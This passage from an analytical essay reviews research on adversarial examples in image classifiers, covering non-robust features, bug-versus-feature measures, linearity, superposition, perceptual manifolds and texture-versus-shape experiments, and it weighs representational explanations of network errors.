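The journal *Distill* invited several researchers to comment on the experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the wrong-label results. None of the commentators reported a failed attempt, and the disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

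One worry is that the perturbations add traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, half of the cats and half of the dogs get the label "cat", and the perturbation raises the feature to 1.1 for those cats and −0.9 for those dogs. The pictures labelled "cat" then average 0.1, and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. The feature now weakly predicts the new label, although no perturbation came close to reversing its sign, and a network could learn from this small difference.

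Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested the idea with ten features that he could prove to be robust. A simple classifier trained on only these features of the random-label collection got 23.5% of ordinary test photographs right, so leakage accounts for some of the result. The same method trained on the shifted collection got only 6.8%, which is below chance. There, the robust features of a cat are paired with the label "deer", and the perturbations are too small to reverse those features, so a classifier that relies on them learns the wrong answer. Goh therefore thinks that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy obtained by training on the shifted collection.

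The shifted collection also counts against the "containment" that Buckner took from Goh, in which a reliable feature becomes fragile because the network adds a useless one to it. The sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature, which Goh considers a flaw in the definition of that term. But a perturbation would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted collection would link the reliable part to the wrong class and do badly on ordinary photographs. The networks did fairly well on them, so containments can't be the full explanation.

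In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) obtained a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network on images that were all mislabeled, and it still did well on the original test set. He concludes that the wrong-label experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors.

The published reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), explains how this could happen. Suppose a fairly accurate network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network that learns from this error will also associate green with frogs, and will get many real frogs right. This is a good reply, because the second network can succeed only if the first network's errors followed a feature that works on ordinary pictures. But Wallace's result shows that the wrong-label method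 reveals whatever a network relies on, including features that people can easily see, so the method doesn't by itself show that the useful part of a perturbation is invisible or alien.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make perturbations that contain no features of the target class. The usual method changes the pixels in the direction that raises the target class's score fastest. To get a picture of a dog classified as an aeroplane, this method may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for changes that fooled the original network while the other ten still gave the right label.

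He found them easily. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, his method fooled the original network on 98.6% of attempts, close to the usual method's 99.6%. The usual perturbations also fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, but his fooled it only 0.8% of the time, even though that network was not among the ten he had used.

He then repeated the wrong-label experiment with shifted classes. A network trained on his adversarial examples got 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right. It gave 75.9% the shifted label, calling a cat "deer", so it had learned from the visible features and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. With the usual perturbations, the network gave 23.7% the right label and 40.4% the shifted one. It had learned something from these perturbations, but the visible features still had more influence. When he limited the total change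 instead, the right label became more common than the shifted one, at 33.2% against 27.3%. How strongly networks rely on fragile features therefore depends on the attack that produced the pictures.

Nakkiran also described a task in which fragile features play no role. Each picture is all white or all black, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could get every picture right even if someone changed each pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then reverse its answer for almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Memorising the mislabelled pictures caused the weakness, because it bent the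 boundary between the classes so that it ran close to almost every picture.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs or that they come only from the data, a point already made in a footnote to the original paper. They claim instead that fixing the bugs will not be enough, since networks will still learn fragile features that predict the label. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that failed to fool other networks were also useless for training them.

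### How many are bugs

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it would be useful to know how common each is. Crawford and colleagues call examples "adversarial bugs" if they work without adding or removing any feature of the data, and propose a measure of how close an example comes to being one.

They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They average the four networks' probabilities for the original picture and for the altered one, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between ordinary photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the alteration as they would to a real change of animal, while a score near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the alteration exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network.

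For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, the proportion of low scores among successful attacks fell sharply as the attacks got stronger:

| Limit per pixel value | Photographs still labelled correctly | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
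| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore account for a large share of the successes of very weak attacks and almost none of the successes of stronger ones. Crawford and colleagues suggest that reaching a network's blind spots often takes a smaller change to a picture than altering the picture's features does. Once the limit on the size of the change is high enough to allow both, the usual method of attack mostly finds features, because features strongly influence which changes raise a score.

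Dividing the examples by a score is more meaningful because the two groups also behave differently in other respects. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples. Those made in the usual way kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, protects mainly against bugs. At the weakest setting, it reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average size of the change needed to alter a picture's features stayed at 0.38, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training protects against both groups, and raised that average to 1.61.

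The measure's weak point is its assumption that whatever identical networks have in common comes from the data. Networks of one design could also share an artefact of that design, of the sort Buckner describes, which the measure would count as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues observed transfer between different designs, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out. Crawford and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption may fail for networks whose performance varies a lot between training runs, and they expect a continuum between bugs and features rather than two separate kinds.

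We can't tell from these figures which kind of error the altered panda caused. The panda's perturbation also changed each pixel value by about one step, but the photograph has far more pixels than a CIFAR-10 picture, so the total change is much larger.

### Useful for labels and little else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a network learn labels, but doubt that they are real features of images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a mark that an attacker adds to the training pictures of one class so that the network gives that class's label whenever the mark appears. The mark predicts the label very well but has nothing to do with what the pictures show.

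They propose that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning. They built robust and non-robust datasets as in the first experiment above and used them to train networks by three methods that don't need labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and expressed its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with ordinary photographs.

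On CIFAR-10, the picture-matching method reached 0.791 with robust features and 0.433 with non-robust ones. The lowest result for non-robust features with any method was 0.307. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the noise-removing method reached 0.861 with robust features and only 0.141 with non-robust ones, though ordinary training with labels still reached 0.645 with the non-robust features. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

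This is good evidence that non-robust features are narrow. For example, they carry little of the structure that a network needs to fill in a missing patch. The finding is weaker evidence that they aren't real, because Li and colleagues extracted them with a network that had learned from labels, so it isn't surprising that they suit learning from labels best. The comparison with backdoors is also flawed, because a backdoor mark predicts the label only where someone has planted it, whereas the non-robust features in the wrong-label experiment helped networks label ordinary, unaltered photographs.

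A feature can also pass the test without being relevant to the task. Snow would probably pass easily, since a network that fills in hidden patches has to learn what snow looks like, but snow is a bad reason to call a husky a wolf.

### Errors on photographs nobody has altered

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features cause errors even on unaltered photographs. Most discussion assumes that these features help on ordinary photographs and do harm only when someone manipulates them. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%.

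The last group, 2,140 photographs, makes up about 18% of the ordinary network's errors. Zhang and colleagues think that in these pictures fragile features point to the wrong class and outweigh better evidence. When they removed the finest detail from the pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy on this group rose from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter reduced its accuracy on the photographs that both networks had labelled correctly from 100% to 85.1%.

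The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the group consists entirely of errors, so any change to the pictures can only raise the accuracy or leave it at zero. If many of these photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, a small change of almost any kind would correct some of them. Consistent with this, trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group and added about as many others, so its size hardly changed. Two ordinary networks with different random starts would also disagree about some photographs, so the existence of the group doesn't show that fragile features created it. The groups are also based on labels alone, so hesitant errors count as much as confident ones.

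In a further test, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse structure of one that both networks had labelled correctly. The combination got the first photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they took a misclassified photograph apart and put it back together, it kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time. Whatever misleads the network therefore depends on how the fine detail fits the rest of the picture. Unlike the elephant skin in the two-cue classifier, the fine detail is not a sign of the wrong class that can be moved from one picture to another.

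This makes a tracking explanation of these errors harder to complete, because a researcher can't say that the fine detail was correlated with the wrong label in training. A feature of the whole picture might have been, but someone would have to identify it.

### Why a useful feature is not yet a content

Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Their experiments don't support the further conclusion that the network represents gibbons by means of features people can't see.

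Usefulness in their sense is a relation between pictures and labels. Feature B above has a usefulness of 0.9 whether or not any network computes it, so its usefulness can't give content to a network's states. The wrong-label experiment shows that networks do use such features, which satisfies the third test that Baker and colleagues describe. But we can still describe the whole experiment in terms of tracking. The 5% of pictures where B has the wrong sign lower the average a little, but the definition doesn't make B false of those pictures.

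Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Suppose that a feature f depends on the shape of an animal's face. Let f′ have the same value as f for every unaltered photograph, but the opposite value when someone has added a certain faint pattern. Usefulness is averaged over unaltered photographs, so the two features are equally useful, but only f is robust.

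Suppose that one of a network's states follows f′. The state is false of an altered panda if it represents the shape of the face, but true if it represents whatever f′ measures. The usefulness of f′ is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the network has misrepresented the panda.

Defenders of representational content can answer with Shea's theory, on which a state that tracks a fragile feature represents a gibbon for the same reason that a state that tracks snow represents a wolf. The state therefore misrepresents the altered panda as a gibbon. In this argument, the task determines what counts as an error, and the feature's usefulness for prediction explains only why training kept it.

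### What a mixed population means for each explanation

The usual non-representational explanation is that the network responded to features that correlated with the label in training. This works very well for adversarial examples that transfer between networks, but not for the bugs. Nakkiran's perturbations contain nothing that helped a new network recognise the target class, so no correlation between feature and label explains why the original network misclassified the perturbed images. Those errors can still be explained without content, by a particular network's starting weights, the mislabelled pictures it memorised, or the way it packs features into overlapping directions (superposition). But such an explanation depends on the network as well as the data, so knowing the correlations in the training photographs is not enough to predict the error.

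Bugs are the more promising cases for a defender of content. The four extra networks provide an imperfect way to check for a feature G without relying on the state that usually tracks it. If the attacked network changes its classification and the other four hardly respond, that is some reason to think the state is active without G. That would be an error even if the state is about G rather than gibbons. An opponent can still call it a malfunction, like the reversed texture value in the two-cue classifier, and deny that the network represented anything falsely. The bug might also arise in the last layer even though the earlier states are accurate, in which case it would be what Baker and colleagues call misuse.

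The view that the network is right about an unnamed feature covers only the examples that transfer, so none of these explanations covers all adversarial examples. The mix of bugs and misleading evidence also changes with the strength of the attack. The same photograph of a cat may become a bug when each pixel value is changed by one step, and an example of misleading evidence when each is changed by eight. To explain a particular confident error, researchers have to find out which of the two it is.

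## How the network's internal geometry produces adversarial errors

Researchers have looked to a network's geometry to explain why a change too small to see moves its score so far, and to explain the adversarial bugs, which depend on the weights of one particular network. Knowing which features a perturbation contains explains neither. Researchers have therefore studied the directions in which a network's scores change fastest, the angles between the directions in which it stores features, and the shape of the set of images that it labels with confidence.

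### Many tiny changes add up

In 2014, many researchers suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. A linear score is a weighted sum of the input values. To raise it as far as possible without changing any value by more than ε, an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes pushes the score upwards. With n values and an average weight size of m, the total is:

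change in score = ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Suppose the score is the "gibbon" logit minus the "panda" logit and starts at −2, so the classifier gives "panda" a probability of 88%. After the attack, the score is 3.9 and the classifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 98%.

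Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than when every change pushes it the same way. A network can therefore cope well with noisy photographs and still be easy to attack. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network trained on handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A version trained with random noise of the same size still mislabelled 86.2%, with an average confidence of 97.3%. Adversarial training reduced the errors to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in them was still 81.4%.

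The clearest demonstration used a classifier with no hidden layers, which told 3s from 7s by a single weighted sum of the pixels. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when each pixel was shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

Linearity can't fully explain adversarial errors in deep networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks work better when they recalculate the best direction after each small step than when they take one large step. If a network were exactly linear, the best direction would never change, so recalculating it wouldn't help. The formula also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why some directions in a network are more vulnerable than others.

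### Features in overlapping directions

A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than 20 features there, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. They measure the overlap of two directions of length 1 by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

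Suppose that feature i has direction vᵢ and is active with strength aᵢ. A later layer that reads feature j by measuring how far the activations point along vⱼ gets:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features. A network can remove small amounts of interference by ignoring any reading below a threshold. This works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once.

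Suppose the threshold is 1 and a target direction overlaps each of 100 others by 0.1. An ordinary picture that activates five of the others at strength 1.0 adds 5 × 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's reading, which the threshold removes. An attacker who activates all 100 at strength 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.0, which passes the threshold although the target feature is absent from the picture. The attacker's activation vector is also slightly shorter than the ordinary one (2.0 against 2.24).

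The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with stored features in place of pixels. Superposition also gives a reason why the vulnerable directions exist. Overlap lets the network store more features, and it adds little error during training because photographs almost never activate a hundred unrelated features weakly at once.

### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a small network trained to compress 100 numbers, each counted as a feature, into 20 and then rebuild the original 100. They trained 30 such networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to a tenth of the time, because superposition increases when features are rare. They then changed the inputs, by up to 10% of the average input's length, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

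The networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement is fairly safe because activating one feature in a pair can only lower the reading of the other, and the threshold discards negative readings. Gorton and Lewis also tested the opposite causal direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

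Changing how often features occur also changes the data, so the first result doesn't isolate superposition perfectly. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate superposition's effect, since rarer features give an attacker fewer active units to work through. The network also has no labels, which is a larger gap in explaining confident errors, because it can reconstruct its input badly but can't misclassify a panda as a gibbon.

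Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Its inputs come in groups, one for each class, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. They can therefore recalculate the correct label after any change to the inputs, and they count a change as adversarial only if it alters the network's answer but not the correct label. The network has to pass its information about all the classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

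The most efficient attack provably changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference vector, which is the target class's direction minus the original class's. Suppose there are three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 uses the difference (−1, 1). It lowers the inputs for class 1 and raises those for class 2 by the same amount. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the difference is 0 and the attack does not change its inputs. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, so the attack changes the inputs for class 3 more than any others. Half of the shift towards class 2 then comes from inputs that are evidence for neither class 1 nor class 2.

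The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by computer closely matched this formula. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the attack follows the gradient, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest. In a linear network like this one, that is nearly the direction in the formula. An attack that doesn't use these gradients still scored 0.55 with 90 classes, which is more informative.

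The best evidence comes from removing superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight.

Experiments with the same toy classifier suggest that errors transfer between networks when correlations in the training data lead the networks to arrange their directions similarly. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs for particular pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement,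 and 98% of attacks transferred.

Correlations in the data can give several networks the same interference, so an attack can transfer between them even when much of it consists of inputs that don't predict the target label. This complicates the argument that errors transfer because perturbations contain predictive features. Crawford and colleagues' measure for separating bugs from features would count such an attack as a feature, because the comparison networks would respond to it too.

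### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues studied only its last step, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps between class directions predict which other classes' scores an attack should change. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes' scores, along with the networks' accuracy. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255.

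| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap in the last layer clearly affects which scores an attack disturbs. But widening the layer didn't protect the networks, as it should have if overlap were the main reason that attacks succeed. The attack overturned about 80% of correct answers in the narrowest network and about 85% in the widest. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably conclude that the narrow layer doesn't just make networks worse at everything. The same figures also show that something other than interference between the classes was enough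 to make the widest network fragile. It may be interference in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. When each sum could use the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks had less superposition, which would mean fewer features to account for and less interference between them.

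They also counted active directions. In the network's last stage, ordinary photographs activated 126 directions on average. An attack made in many small steps raised this to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders might also use extra directions because the attacked activations are unlike those they were trained to reconstruct. Counting active directions for pictures that are altered just as much but still labeled correctly would help separate the two explanations.

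These experiments test only whether robust training changes superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network to see whether the network becomes more robust, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability is caused by superposition.

### What robust training does to superposition

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training causes a network to drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. He used the toy network from Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong (multiplied by 6.0) to represent robust features and 70 faint (multiplied by 0.2) to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while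 the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input's length, or about 1 by a rough calculation. No faint feature can exceed 0.2, so the attack could be several times larger than any of them, and a network trained against such attacks gains little by keeping them. The toy network also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues meant a feature that predicts the label but that an attacker can reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation. His results show how dropping fragile features could reduce superposition, but they don't show that image classifiers do this.

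Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted "effective features". If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to direction i, the count is:

effective features = e^H, where H = −(the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

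In small networks trained to separate two classes of simple images, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later layers gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while those without it have to use fewer.

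These findings conflict less than they seem to. ImageNet has a thousand classes and ResNet-18 is a fairly small network, so the reduction that Gorton and Lewis inferred is expected from the pattern that Bereska and colleagues describe. Elimadi's toy network is also short of space. But the gains in wide networks are evidence against the claim that a network's vulnerability is proportional to its amount of superposition. The arrangement of the directions must matter as well as their number, as the safety of opposite pairs suggests. Gorton and Lewis also found that their robust toy networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict.

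### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples without looking inside the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. If the manifold for "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, almost any picture will be close to an image in it, and a small change will be enough to make the network confidently label the picture a cat.

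To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Equal variances in three directions give 3. Variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.04, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

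CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. For an ordinary network, the samples for each class had a dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. ImageNet images have 150,528 values, and the dimension was over 130,000 for the network's samples and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which compares images with text, gave similar results, and its samples for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom".

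Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks that differed in how well they resisted attacks on CIFAR-10. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Even for the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250. Samples from most of the sets look like noise to people, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets of robust networks look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

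An important weakness of the measure is that the set's dimension is not independent of its distance from random images. Random noise already spreads out almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after tiny changes to noise images, the samples are still essentially noise, and their dimension will be close to the maximum whatever the rest of the set looks like. The method therefore creates some of the correlation between dimension and distance. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from real photographs and found slightly shorter distances. This supports the claim that every class is close by, but the dimension figures still come from samples that began as noise.

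The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compared all the images that a network would confidently call cats with a collection of cat photographs. People would also recognise cats in drawings, noisy pictures and photographs with odd colours, so the human set must be larger than the collection, though it surely doesn't include static. The evidence from the 18 networks is also correlational, since adversarial training changes much else about a network. The only direct demonstration that more dimensions bring a set closer to other points uses an idealised ellipsoid instead of a network's set. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072.

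### What content adds to the arithmetic

The linear account supports the non-representational explanation. The classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had no states between the pixels and the output, so no internal state could have misrepresented anything. It still misclassified 99% of altered digits. Adversarial errors therefore don't require misrepresentation inside the network. Someone who favours the representational explanation can reply that deep networks do have intermediate states, and that their errors may have a different cause.

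The dimensional account does not directly favour either representational or non-representational explanations, because it concerns only images and labels. It does worsen the disjunction problem for causal theories of content, since the internal state that produces the label "cat" would then be about both cats and a vast range of static. It also makes a classifier's success look less robust, which weakens the case for content on Shea's theory.

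Superposition offers further support for explaining these errors in terms of representational content. In the example with 100 overlapping directions, suppose that the 100 are at right angles to one another. The target direction must then be exactly a tenth of their sum, and activating all of them at 0.2 produces the same activations as the target feature alone at a strength of 2.0. Later layers must therefore process the two cases identically. If the target direction represents fur, a picture without fur can put the layer in the same state as a picture that contains it.

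This mistake differs from labelling a cat with elephant skin "elephant", where the texture value represented the texture accurately. Here the state misrepresents even the feature it normally goes with, so the view that the network is correctly detecting an unnamed feature of the picture doesn't apply. Describing the error as a false activation marks this difference, which a list of activations alone wouldn't show, because the activations are the same whether or not the fur is there.

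Opponents of representational explanations can also identify the error, because in training the direction was active when there was fur, and the attack activated it without fur. Nothing in the network has broken, since every weight does what it did in training, although opponents might call the error a malfunction, as they did with the reversed texture value. Defenders can compare the error to a bee's dance after the flowers have gone, which is false although the bee danced correctly. Opponents can compare it equally well to a frog's snap at a lead pellet, which on Hutto and Myin's view misses its target without anything in the frog being false.

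Attributing representational content to the network does not improve the predictions in the toy models. The overlaps between class directions alone determine which inputs an attacker should change and by how much. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula implies. We could not have predicted which inputs would stay unchanged from the claim that the network falsely represents fur.

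Nobody can write down all the directions and overlaps in a real classifier, so a description in terms of content might be more useful there. But it is also harder to establish that an activation is false. The experimenters chose the features of the toy models, so they could check whether a feature was present without relying on the network. There is no such check for a direction that an autoencoder finds in ResNet-18. If an altered image of a panda activates a direction that usually goes with gibbon fur patterns, the activation may be interference, or the perturbation may contain a faint pattern that the direction has always responded to.

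## What texture and shape experiments show about the features models use

It is hard to tell which features of an ordinary photograph a network responded to, because nobody can list them all. Researchers have tried to address this by building pictures from parts from known sources, such as the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

### The cue-conflict experiment

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, a method that repaints one picture so that its fine-scale patterns match those of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from 48 pictures, mostly patches of skin or fur for animals, and many copies of the object side by side for things like bottles. All four networks in the experiment had labelled these source pictures correctly, so a network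 that missed the cat in a cue-conflict image had recognised it in the original photograph.

Ten people looked at the images for a fifth of a second each and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, chose among the same 16 categories. The experiment's score ignores answers that match neither source:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

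The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks have a "texture bias".

The score counts labels and doesn't measure confidence, but the published probabilities for the cat with elephant skin show that ResNet-50 was only moderately confident in "elephant" and gave almost no probability to "cat". It labelled a plain patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. Giving the skin a cat's shape reduced this to 63.9%, but most of the lost probability went to "indri", a kind of lemur. The top three classes add up to 99.9%, so the other 997, including every breed of cat, shared about 0.1%.

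### Where the preference comes from

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the object's shape but made its local texture useless for predicting the label. Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape share from 22% to 81%.

They also tested networks that can't relate distant parts of a picture. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones. Since a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without using outlines, ordinary training does little to make it learn them.

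Part of the preference for texture comes from how researchers prepare pictures for training. They usually crop a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts off the object's outline. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropping the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. In another of the paper's experiments, networks trained on large letters made of small copies of another letter learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the convolutional design doesn't force a network to rely on texture.

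### Problems with the images and the score

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticizes the test images because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the evidence for the texture's class. It also notes that the icons people clicked on to answer showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. They measured how well people agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

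kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for texture was only 0.29 in the original cue-conflict images, compared with 0.80 in REFINED-BIAS, a new set that Kim and colleagues built. For shape, it was 0.73 in the original images and 0.98 in the new ones. If people chose among 16 equally popular answers, they would agree by chance 6.25% of the time. A kappa of 0.29 would then mean that two people gave the same answer about a third of the time, while 0.80 would mean about 81%.

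The 95.9% for people is therefore hard to interpret, since they may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture. This objection applies less to the result for networks, because they picked the texture's class far more often than the shape's.

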